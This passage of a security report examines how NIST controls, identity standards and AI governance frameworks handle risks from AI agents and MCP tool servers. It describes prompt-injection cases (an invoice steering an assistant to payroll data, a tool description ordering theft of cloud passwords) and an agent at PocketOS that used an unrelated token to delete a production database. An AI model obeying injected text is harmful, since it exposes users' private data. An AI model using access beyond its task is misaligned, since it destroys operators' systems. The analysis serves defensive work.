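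A model that never followed injected instructions would remove much of this danger, and Anthropic has published encouraging results. According to Willison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent in "auto mode", in which software approves or blocks actions in place of the user. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison would like independent confirmation, and he doubts auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions include running a malicious package before the project's tests. His caution seems right, because an attacker can choose from far more than 72 scenarios.

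### What the existing controls could express

Four parts of SP 800-53 come close to addressing the problem. The wording in the last column below is not from NIST, but an organisation could adopt it when tailoring the controls.

| Control | What organisations usually apply it to | What it could require for agents |
|---|---|---|
| CM-7, Least Functionality | Ports, protocols and installed programs | No agent has tools from all three groups |
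| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Firewalls and gateways | The harness blocks sending once a session has used private data and outside content |
| SA-9, External System Services | Cloud and IT providers under contract | A tool server's operator announces changes before they take effect |
| SR family, Supply Chain Risk Management | Vendors and the components they supply | The firm confirms who publishes a server and approves each version |

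CM-7 requires an organisation to limit a system to the capabilities it needs. Priya's firm needs all 12 tools for office work, so it could list them all as essential and satisfy the control. It would do better to make a separate list for each task. One agent could read invoices and the ledger but not send anything, and another could email suppliers without access to private files. An auditor can check these lists against the agents' settings before either agent runs.

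In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for agents that run networks and cloud services. They define each level of autonomy by which tools an agent may use to read data, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. The scheme is their synthesis of other research, and they acknowledge that the evidence becomes much thinner as agents move from diagnosing problems to changing systems.

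AC-4 requires a system to enforce the organisation's policy on where information may go. The organisation writes that policy, so it can include Willison's combination. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test environment for tool servers, has a precise condition that the policy could start from. It counts a confidentiality violation when recorded tool traffic or saved state shows that sensitive content from a protected source has reached a destination the attacker controls. Unlike the testers, Priya's firm doesn't know which destination belongs to the attacker, so its rule has to block more transfers.

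The harness also can't just search outgoing messages for private data. If the model has read a salary of 41,200, it can write the number in words or encode it in a web address, and a filter looking for "41,200" will miss it. The harness can instead mark the whole session, setting one mark when the agent first reads private data and another when it first reads outside content. If both marks are present when the model requests a sending tool, the harness blocks the request, whatever the message contains.

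The disadvantage is that the assistant could no longer do what Priya wanted, which was to email a supplier after comparing an invoice with the ledger. It could instead draft the email for her to send, or the firm could let it email only a short list of recipients. OpenAI made a similar trade-off with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests. Willison approves of the design, while OpenAI's security chief says the mode is not meant for everyone.

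So a firm can write the full rule under AC-4 if it tailors the control, or a simpler version under CM-7. But it would already have to know about the three-part combination, because neither control would lead it to look for one.

### Why inventories and change records leave tools out

A firm can't apply these rules to tools it doesn't know about. NIST's inventory control, CM-8, covers system components such as laptops, servers and installed programs. Priya's assistant would probably take up one line in that inventory. Its 12 tools and their descriptions are on servers that other companies may run, and the permitted sequences of tool calls aren't recorded anywhere. Koi, a security company that sells a product for finding MCP servers, claims that they don't appear in any asset inventory. That is surely too strong, but staff can often connect a server without asking anyone.

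Change control (CM-3) has a related gap because it normally begins when somebody inside the organisation proposes a change. If the operator of a remote server rewrites a tool's description, nothing changes on the organisation's own systems, so nobody opens a ticket. The new text arrives in the next "tools/list" response and goes into the model's prompt.

Changing a tool's description can be enough for an attack. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce an example from the research company Invariant Labs, in which a tool is described as fetching user data. The description also contains an instruction to read a file of cloud passwords first and include its contents in one of the tool's inputs. The agent opens the file with another tool, which may have passed its own review.

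The official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, doesn't help much either. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 72,606 version records there and found no tool definitions in any, because the registry's format has no place for them. A firm that wants a history of tool definitions has to save each server's tool list when it approves the server and compare later copies with it.

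### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a developer called "phanpak" published a package named postmark-mcp on npm, the main public store for JavaScript code. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every message to the developer's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

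The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, which left two days for users to come to trust it. These dates suggest a much shorter history than the one described by Koi, which discovered the change. Koi said the tool had earned its users' trust over 15 clean versions, and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before turning malicious. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reports 1,643 in total. Koi's figure of about 300 affected organisations assumes that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use, and Koi calls its impact figures a guess. It is unknown how many emails the developer received.

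The attack required no prompt injection. The model called the email tool correctly, the email went to the intended recipient, and the tool returned a success message. The package's code sent the extra copy, so even a careful check of the tool's description would not have revealed it.

An ordinary supplier check, of the kind the SR family asks for, would have stopped the malicious package. Postmark says it had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident, so a firm that checked the publisher with Postmark would have rejected the package. Pinning the version and reviewing each update would have protected only those who had installed one of the early versions. Anyone who first installed the package after 17 September would have pinned a malicious version.

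SA-9 would have been less useful because it relies on an organisation setting requirements for an outside provider and monitoring whether the provider meets them. That works for a cloud company under contract, but it is hard to apply to a stranger like phanpak, who published a free package and deleted it when researchers asked questions.

Digital signatures, often suggested as a solution, prove that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Requiring Postmark's signature would have exposed the impersonation, but a signature from phanpak would have been as valid on the malicious version as on the clean ones. Maloyan and Namiot describe the proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which combines signatures with versions that nobody can change after publication. This would expose a rewritten description, but a remote server could still run different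 code behind the same signed description.

Signatures don't address harmful sequences. Even if reputable companies had signed all 12 of Priya's tools, the 60 risky combinations would remain, because a signature doesn't record which other tools the firm will connect.

The incident has no CVE number, but Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) files it under CWE-506, the category for embedded malicious code. Similar packages have appeared since. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded one that imitated the official server for the PostgreSQL database and sent out the name of the user's computer as soon as it was installed. Checking the publisher would have helped in that case, though watching for later changes would not.

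### How common are weak servers?

Kraishan's census is the best recent measurement. In August 2026, Kraishan collected the entries for all 21,643 servers in the official registry, obtained source code for 14,353 of them, and scanned the code for 31 patterns that suggest a security weakness. Kraishan also checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them correct. This check makes the study more useful than one that reports only raw results.

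The correction is large for some weaknesses. The scanner flagged command injection, which lets an attacker slip a system command into a tool's input, on 1.06% of servers. Only 7 of the 42 findings Kraishan checked were real, so the corrected figure is 0.18%.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper authentication | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Software dependencies without fixed versions | 2.96% | 2.75% |
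| Passes the caller's credential to another service | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | – |

Overall, about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness after correction. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, probably the most discussed attack on MCP, but it could have missed disguised ones. Still, the result suggests a security team should look for servers without a login before looking for poisoned descriptions.

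Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. About 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers, which Kraishan calls silent drift. For most of these servers, the general description in the registry entry had been rewritten, which could be as minor as a corrected typing error. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but users cannot tell from the registry whether a move is routine or a takeover.

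In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, actively tested 414 of them instead of reading their code, and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8% had no OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access. This is far higher than Kraishan's 6.83% because the two studies measured different things. Many servers in the registry run only on the user's own computer, and a server without OAuth may use another kind of login. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared about three days later, so a firm's quarterly inventory would soon be out of date.

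Neither study measured harmful combinations, and vulnerability records don't capture them either. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities among 119 CVE records, mostly familiar coding errors such as command injection. EchoLeak received a CVE record because Microsoft combined the risky capabilities in a single product, but Priya's firm itself combined 12 tools that all work as intended.

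### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database, with no attacker involved. The company's founder was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the company's founder, describes how the agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The request took nine seconds and deleted the production data and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything.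 At first, the newest backup he could restore was three months old.

Railway recovered the data, according to a 27 April announcement by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

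Crane writes that every Railway token has full power and cannot be limited. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging could not have touched the production volume. However, the project and environment limits he lists control where a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. That complaint is still valid, since someone who manages domains in production doesn't need to delete databases there.

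Least privilege (AC-6) would therefore have stopped the deletion if Crane had used a token that could only manage domains. A delay would have made the deletion harmless. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane also calls for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone. SP 800-53 enhancement AC-3(2) requires two people to approve specified actions. Asking one busy user to click "approve" is much weaker. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was promoting its automatic alternative to these requests, but the result fits the common experience of people clicking through repeated warnings. Delaying deletion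 is safer because it leaves time to undo a mistake that nobody notices straight away.

A list of approved tools would not have revealed the danger at PocketOS, because it would have included the agent's command-line tool without mentioning that it could delete databases. The tool can call any service for which the agent finds a token, and the agent used it to reach Railway. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. At PocketOS, the agent had the command-line tool, and Railway accepted its request because the token was valid.

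## Why do identity controls lose track of who acted?

A token check like Railway's shows which credential somebody used and what it allows, but not who wanted the action. Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

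The operating system had checked only whether the compiler could write to the billing file. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit access to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, which fits Hardy's view that better access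 lists would not have helped.

Priya's assistant is a confused deputy because it can open the payroll file and whoever wrote the malicious invoice can't. Its problem is harder to fix than the compiler's because its model can't reliably distinguish Priya's request from the text of the invoice. The compiler's code always distinguished the customer's file name from its own, and only lacked a way to pass that distinction to the operating system. Capabilities would still help if Priya gave the assistant access only to this week's invoices. They would help less if she asked it to find out why an invoice was so high, because she would have to give it access to many more files.

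### Four kinds of misuse

Agent identity misuse covers four situations, which differ in who uses the credential and who wants the action.

| Case | Example | Who uses the credential | Who wants the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | A thief copies the assistant's token and uses it on another computer | The thief | The thief |
| Steered agent | Hidden text in an invoice leads the assistant to the payroll file | The assistant | The attacker |
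| Overreaching agent | The PocketOS agent deletes a volume to fix a credential problem | The agent | No person |
| Agent misled by another agent | A program posing as the firm's approvals agent tells the assistant to pay a bill | The assistant | Whoever controls the program |

An attacker may also manipulate the firm's real approvals agent into passing on a bad instruction under its own name.

Surveys tend to count thefts together with cases where an agent exceeded its task. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. That figure is hard to use without knowing how many incidents were of each kind.

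US agencies have begun to separate two of the cases. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". (An executive order that September required US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The PocketOS deletion would probably meet this definition, but the invoice attack would not, because the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. The distinction helps a firm decide what to repair, but an analyst can't apply it until she knows what the agent had read.

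### One database read in three logs

Suppose the assistant reads the salaries table in the firm's database at 14:06. The log entry depends on which of three possible ways the assistant got its authority.

- **A shared service account** belongs to software, and several programs log in with it. The firm creates the account once and gives the password to each new program, including the assistant.
- **A user's delegated token** lets the assistant act as Priya after she has logged in and agreed. Giving it her password, or running it under her account on her laptop, has much the same effect.
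- **A distinct agent identity** gives the assistant its own name and credential, along with a record of the person it is acting for.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people sharing their own credentials with agents as a common pattern. It also warns that an agent could ask for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user. People shared passwords long before agents existed, often because the proper route was slow. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who wants to let Carol read Alice's file. Only Alice can add Carol to the access list, so if Alice is away, Bob is likely to give Carol his own login.

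These log entries are invented, but they show the usual difference:

| Field | Shared service account | Priya's delegated token | Distinct agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06:12 | 14:06:12 | 14:06:12 |
| Account | svc-office | priya | priya |
| Acting party | – | – | invoice-agent |
| Application | office-tools | office-assistant | office-assistant |
| Action | Read "salaries" | Read "salaries" | Read "salaries" |
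| Result | Success | Success | Success |

With the shared account, the analyst knows only that somebody or something with the svc-office password read the table. It could have been the assistant, the nightly payroll job or an employee who remembers the password.

When an agent uses Priya's token, the log entry looks as if Priya read the table herself. The application field can show that an agent did it, but not every log has that field, and an agent running under her account on her laptop may not appear under a separate name.

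With the distinct identity, the analyst knows that the assistant read the table on Priya's behalf. She can look up everything else the assistant did that day, check whether it normally reads salaries, and disable it without locking Priya out. But she still can't tell from this entry whether the read originated with Priya, an invoice or the model itself, so she has to ask Priya or find a record of what the model read.

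The database also has to receive the agent's name. If the assistant reaches the database through a web service that logs in with its own account, the database log may contain only the service's account.

Some agents do not act for a user, so there is no user to name. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from those started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. For an agent that runs every night, a firm should at least record who set it up.

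### A token that names two parties

OAuth has had a way to produce the entry in the last column since before AI agents became common. It is set out by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693. It works as follows:

1. The assistant has a token that represents Priya (the subject token) and another that represents the assistant itself (the actor token).
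2. It sends both to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and specifies the service it wants to reach and the access it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy.
4. If the server approves, it can issue a new token with Priya in the "sub" (subject) field and the assistant in the "act" (actor) field.

The service that receives this token can record both names. If the assistant sends only Priya's token, the new token names only her, so the service can't distinguish the assistant from Priya. Even when the assistant sends its own token too, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both. A firm that buys a product with "token exchange" should therefore look at an issued token before relying on its logs.

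The new token can be much narrower than the old one. One example token in the standard works for a single service and lasts 60 seconds. But a single request covering several services can ask for more access than the assistant needs. Suppose it needs to read payroll and write to the ledger. If it requests one token with "read" and "write" for both services, it is also asking for permission to change payroll and read the ledger. Two separate tokens would give it only the two rights it needs.

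Agents can also pass work to each other. If Priya's assistant passes a task to a ledger agent, which passes it to a payments agent, the last token can list all three. But Jones and colleagues require services to treat the earlier agents as "informational only" and ignore them when deciding whether to allow access. The bank's service must therefore judge the request by the payments agent and Priya, even if the list shows that the request passed through an agent the firm no longer trusts. An analyst can still use the list later to help trace where an instruction came from.

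Products may differ in how they record who acted and for whom. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone, and proposes separate fields for the registered application, the person who gave permission and the agent that used it. The proposal is an individual draft, so vendors have no obligation to follow it. Until they agree on a format, a SOC that collects logs from several vendors may have to translate each vendor's records.

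### What workload identity adds

An actor's name is only useful if the authorization server can tell that the right program is using it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each workload, or running piece of software, a cryptographic identity. SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, checks facts about the workload, such as which machine and container it runs in. If they match what the firm registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token. The assistant can then prove its identity without keeping a permanent password in a settings file.

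This makes it much harder for an unknown program to pose as the approvals agent. NIST also recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key, for example with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). A thief who copied such a token would also need the key to use it.

But neither token exchange nor SPIFFE proves that an action matched the user's intent. When the invoice leads the assistant to the payroll file, the authorization server and SPIRE have both done their checks correctly: the assistant may act for Priya, and it is the firm's own software. Both checks still pass because the attacker changed only the text that the model read, not the program or the token.

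Identity companies have noticed the same problem. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov discussed agents that log in with a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) even though nobody has verified their specific intent. iProov has an interest in the problem because it is promoting its own solution, but the description is accurate.

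### How the existing controls handle the four cases

Four controls in SP 800-53 deal most directly with identity. AC-2 requires organisations to manage accounts and monitor their use, and AC-6 requires least privilege. IA-9 requires services to identify and authenticate themselves before communicating. AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires evidence strong enough that someone can't plausibly deny taking an action. The table also includes ATT&CK technique T1078, Valid Accounts, in which an attacker obtains and abuses the credentials of an existing account.

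| Control or technique | Stolen token | Steered agent | Overreaching agent | Agent misled by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2 | Can reveal unusual use | Use may look normal | Helps if the action is unusual | Helps if each agent has its own account |
| AC-6 | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| IA-9 | Helps if the token needs a key | The agent passes | The agent passes | Stops a false name, but not a bad instruction |
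| AU-10 | May blame the agent for the thief's action | Shows who acted, but not who wanted it | Shows who acted, but not why | Shows the last step, and earlier ones if recorded |
| T1078 | Describes the attack | The attacker never obtains the credential | There is no attacker | Applies only if someone stole a credential |

In AU-10, NIST asks for evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. Treating the two alike is reasonable for ordinary software, which does what its code specifies when a person clicks a button, but it causes problems with agents. In the invoice attack, the firm could have perfect evidence that a process acting on Priya's behalf opened the payroll file. That evidence would satisfy AU-10 and make Priya look responsible.

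An organisation can improve on this by tailoring AC-2 through its enhancement AC-2(12), which leaves a blank for the kinds of atypical use to monitor. PocketOS could have written "any deletion of a storage volume by a coding agent", which names an observable event and a clear condition. Such an entry works for a rare action, but not for reading a file, which Priya's assistant does all day.

Many organisations may not apply all four controls. NIST includes AU-10 only in its high baseline and leaves IA-9 out of all three, so an organisation that wants IA-9 has to add it itself.

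### The Drift thefts

The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 are a case that the old controls can describe. Drift is Salesloft's chat product, with an AI assistant that talks to visitors on a company's website. Many customers had given it OAuth tokens to connect to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Google said more than 700 organisations may have been affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens.

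Drift was an AI product, but nobody needed to manipulate its model, and the stolen tokens would have been just as useful if it had been ordinary software. T1078 fits the thefts well, and ATT&CK also has a narrower technique, T1528, for stealing application tokens. Under AC-2, a customer could have monitored Drift's account for unfamiliar network addresses and unusually large exports. Under AC-6, it could have limited the token to fewer records. A token tied to a key would also have been much harder to use elsewhere. NIST (2026) has since finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from this kind of misuse.

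Suppose instead that a website visitor had typed a prompt injection into the chat window and Drift's own assistant had retrieved the records. The requests would have come from Drift's normal addresses, using a token that had never left Drift's systems, and a patient attacker could have kept each export small. T1078 would no longer fit because the attacker would never have held the token. The customer would have lost the same records without the signs that identity controls rely on.

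### Least privilege for an unknown task

Least privilege is the only one of these controls that limits damage in all four cases, but it is hard to set for an agent. AC-6 allows only the access needed for assigned tasks. A developer can list the tables a payroll program reads because the code names them. But when Priya's assistant gets the task "deal with the week's invoices", nobody knows which files it will need until it has opened the invoices.

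Suppose a year's invoices require files from 20 folders, but no single invoice requires more than two. A permanent permission has to cover all 20, which leaves at least 18 unnecessary folders open at any moment. A separate permission for each invoice would cover at most two, but somebody or something has to choose them.

A malicious invoice can influence the choice if the model makes it, and constant requests may wear Priya down if she has to choose. NIST compares this to attackers sending login prompts to a phone until the owner taps "approve". For routine work, it is better to have ordinary software look up the supplier and open that supplier's folders. The attacker then can't reach payroll by rewriting the invoice text, but this method fails when Priya asks an unusual question that the software has no rule for.

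The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "adaptive least privilege" for giving an agent a permission when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards. The Forum lists this as an open research question and notes that it can make agents less useful for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

Newer standards could make permissions more precise. An ordinary token might allow an agent to "read files", while an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe a particular action on a particular record. Many systems can't enforce this level of detail yet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains identity standards, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents rely on for fine-grained results is "still maturing".

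Narrow permissions also work only if the agent can't find broader ones. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still look for vulnerabilities or forgotten credentials. The PocketOS agent found such a credential, so a firm has to clean up old credentials as well as limit new ones.

### The NCCoE project

NIST's main effort on these problems is at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on agents. IT Brew describes the paper as detailing best practices, but it mostly lists candidate standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and asks the public questions. Several of them are close to the problems above:

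- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or last only as long as a task?
- How can an organisation set least privilege when it can't fully predict the agent's actions?
- How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?
- How can logs connect an agent's action to a person's authorisation in a way nobody can later deny?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how can an organisation tell whether the user may see the result?

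Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside an organisation. This is a sensible start, since a firm can register its own agents, but it excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's agent that emails Priya's assistant.

The NCCoE received around 650 emailed responses, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work. Respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more favoured extensions. SpruceID, which sells digital credential software, asked the NCCoE to compare OAuth delegation with a capability model, which would test a version of Hardy's remedy on agents. The NCCoE has since decided to look at consumer agents too.

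*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October 2026 with ten principles. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, agents should have their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's actions should go into a record that it can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Stopping a confused deputy requires several of the principles together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions made by fixed rules.

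These principles suit agents better than the wording of AU-10 does, because they treat the agent and the person as separate parties. They are still design goals, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. On its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis and lists a draft project description as a later step. NCCoE also plans a practice guide with example systems and build details, which an administrator could turn into product settings.

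## Why are AI governance principles hard for a security team to act on?

NIST's ten identity principles deal with credentials, permissions and logs, which a SOC already handles. The better-known AI governance documents cover almost anything an AI system might do wrong, including treating job applicants unfairly, and security is one of many topics.

### Who the documents were written for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five are for anyone who builds or runs AI, and another five are recommendations to governments. The principle on robustness, security and safety calls for systems that work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. Lawmakers can build on that wording, but it was never meant to guide a security analyst's work during a shift.

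NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, or AI RMF, in January 2023. Like the CSF, it has functions divided into categories and subcategories. The four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the AI RMF names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "secure and resilient". NIST is now revising the framework. NIST says the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not add any security detail.

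ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI roughly what ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's AI management system, from ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk. One control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the AI system is in use. This helps a SOC a little, but the organisation chooses which events to record.

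The EU AI Act is the only one of the four that is law. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give it an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life cycle. The article lists several attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection isn't named, though it could reasonably count as an input of that kind. The Act leaves the technical details to standards.

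Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign competent overseers, monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions, keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. The logs, overseers and reporting duty give a SOC more to act on than anything else in the four documents. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so analysts may not know whether they have one until they finish investigating.

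| Document | Written for | What an organisation produces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments and anyone involved with an AI system | No set document, but enough records to trace decisions | Not legally binding |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or acquire AI | Policies, an inventory, risk tolerances and documented evaluations | Voluntary; revision in progress |
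| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want an auditable management system for AI | A policy, risk and impact assessments, and a record of chosen controls | Voluntary; auditors can certify it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | A secure enough system, with documentation | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight, monitoring, stored logs and incident reports | Starts on the same dates |

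EU lawmakers postponed both starting dates in 2026. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later date to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list includes software that screens job applicants, but not software that processes invoices. Priya's assistant would therefore probably fall outside both articles, even though an attacker could use it to steal the payroll file.

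### MEASURE 2.7

The AI RMF's main provision on security is subcategory MEASURE 2.7 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which states that an AI system's "security and resilience", as identified in the Map function, "are evaluated and documented". In the Map function, the organisation describes what the system is for and what could go wrong.

NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory, and its *Playbook FAQ* calls them "actionable". Some are useful. For MEASURE 2.7, myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces advice to run red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system, and to track metrics such as the rate of anomalous events, incident response times and the time an attacker needs to get past a defence. It names data poisoning, adversarial examples and model theft as common concerns, but does not mention prompt injection or tool calls.

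If Priya's firm gave an analyst MEASURE 2.7 and the Playbook and asked for a detection rule, the analyst would have to make five decisions first.

| Decision | What the Playbook offers | What the firm still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | The AI system and the "ecosystems" around it | Whether that includes the mailbox, the 12 tools and the vendor's model |
| Which event? | "Anomalous events" | What is abnormal for an assistant that reads private files all day |
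| Which threshold? | Metrics without values | Whether one such event is enough for an alert |
| Who responds? | A list of roles, including "Operation and Monitoring" | Who may switch off the assistant at night |
| What proves success? | Documented red-team results | Which attacks to try, how many times, and how many may succeed |

MEASURE 2.7 gives the firm no threshold, and under MAP 1.5 the firm has to determine its own risk tolerance. For responses to high-priority risks, NIST suggests taking "risk criteria, tolerances and responses" from existing regulations or professional guidance. Where there is none, an organisation can develop a response plan from ordinary risk management practices. The sheriff's office's lockout control also left a value to be filled in, but the FBI had already set it, and nobody has done the same for a small firm's email assistant.

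The firm can also satisfy MEASURE 2.7 without improving anything. Suppose a consultant sends the assistant 50 injected invoices, four of them work, and the firm files a report with an attack success rate of 8%. The firm has evaluated and documented the system's security, and it would have done so even if 40 had worked. Under other parts of the AI RMF, the firm should respond to high-priority risks, but it decides which risks those are.

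NIST was firmer about safety. In MEASURE 2.6, it asks organisations to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that the system can fail safely. It also mentions real-time monitoring and response times. The firm would still have to supply the numbers, but a bad test result would at least count against it. Adding a similar sentence to MEASURE 2.7 would be an easy improvement for the revision.

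### Why better wording would not be enough

The first difficulty is that the AI RMF describes outcomes rather than the conditions a detection rule needs. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) criticises the AI RMF and the NCSC's machine learning principles for having no mechanism that a machine could use to turn evidence into reproducible security results. This is a very demanding standard, and such a mechanism is also what the paper's own framework supplies. The CSF describes outcomes too, but other organisations have published the details for old threats such as failed logins. Most of that supporting material is still missing for AI systems.

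Timing is another obstacle. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 cover a system from design to retirement, and an organisation might review it every quarter. A SOC responds to individual events, which can be over in seconds (the deletion at PocketOS took nine). The AI RMF also includes monitoring a system's behaviour in production, under MEASURE 2.4, but "behaviour" could mean either that an assistant's summaries are getting worse or that it has just emailed the payroll file to someone outside the organisation.

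Laws that attach a duty to an event are easier to connect to an alert. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for financial SOCs in which every finding cites its evidence and the relevant legal clauses. In the paper's example, somebody impersonates a client by email and requests a transfer of €184,000. The finding has a severity of "medium" and a confidence of 0.71, recommends holding the payment, and cites articles in EU laws on payments, financial resilience and data protection. One of those articles covers incident reporting, so the system can start drafting the report. The paper does not report testing the design in production, and the example is an ordinary scam rather than an attack on an AI agent.

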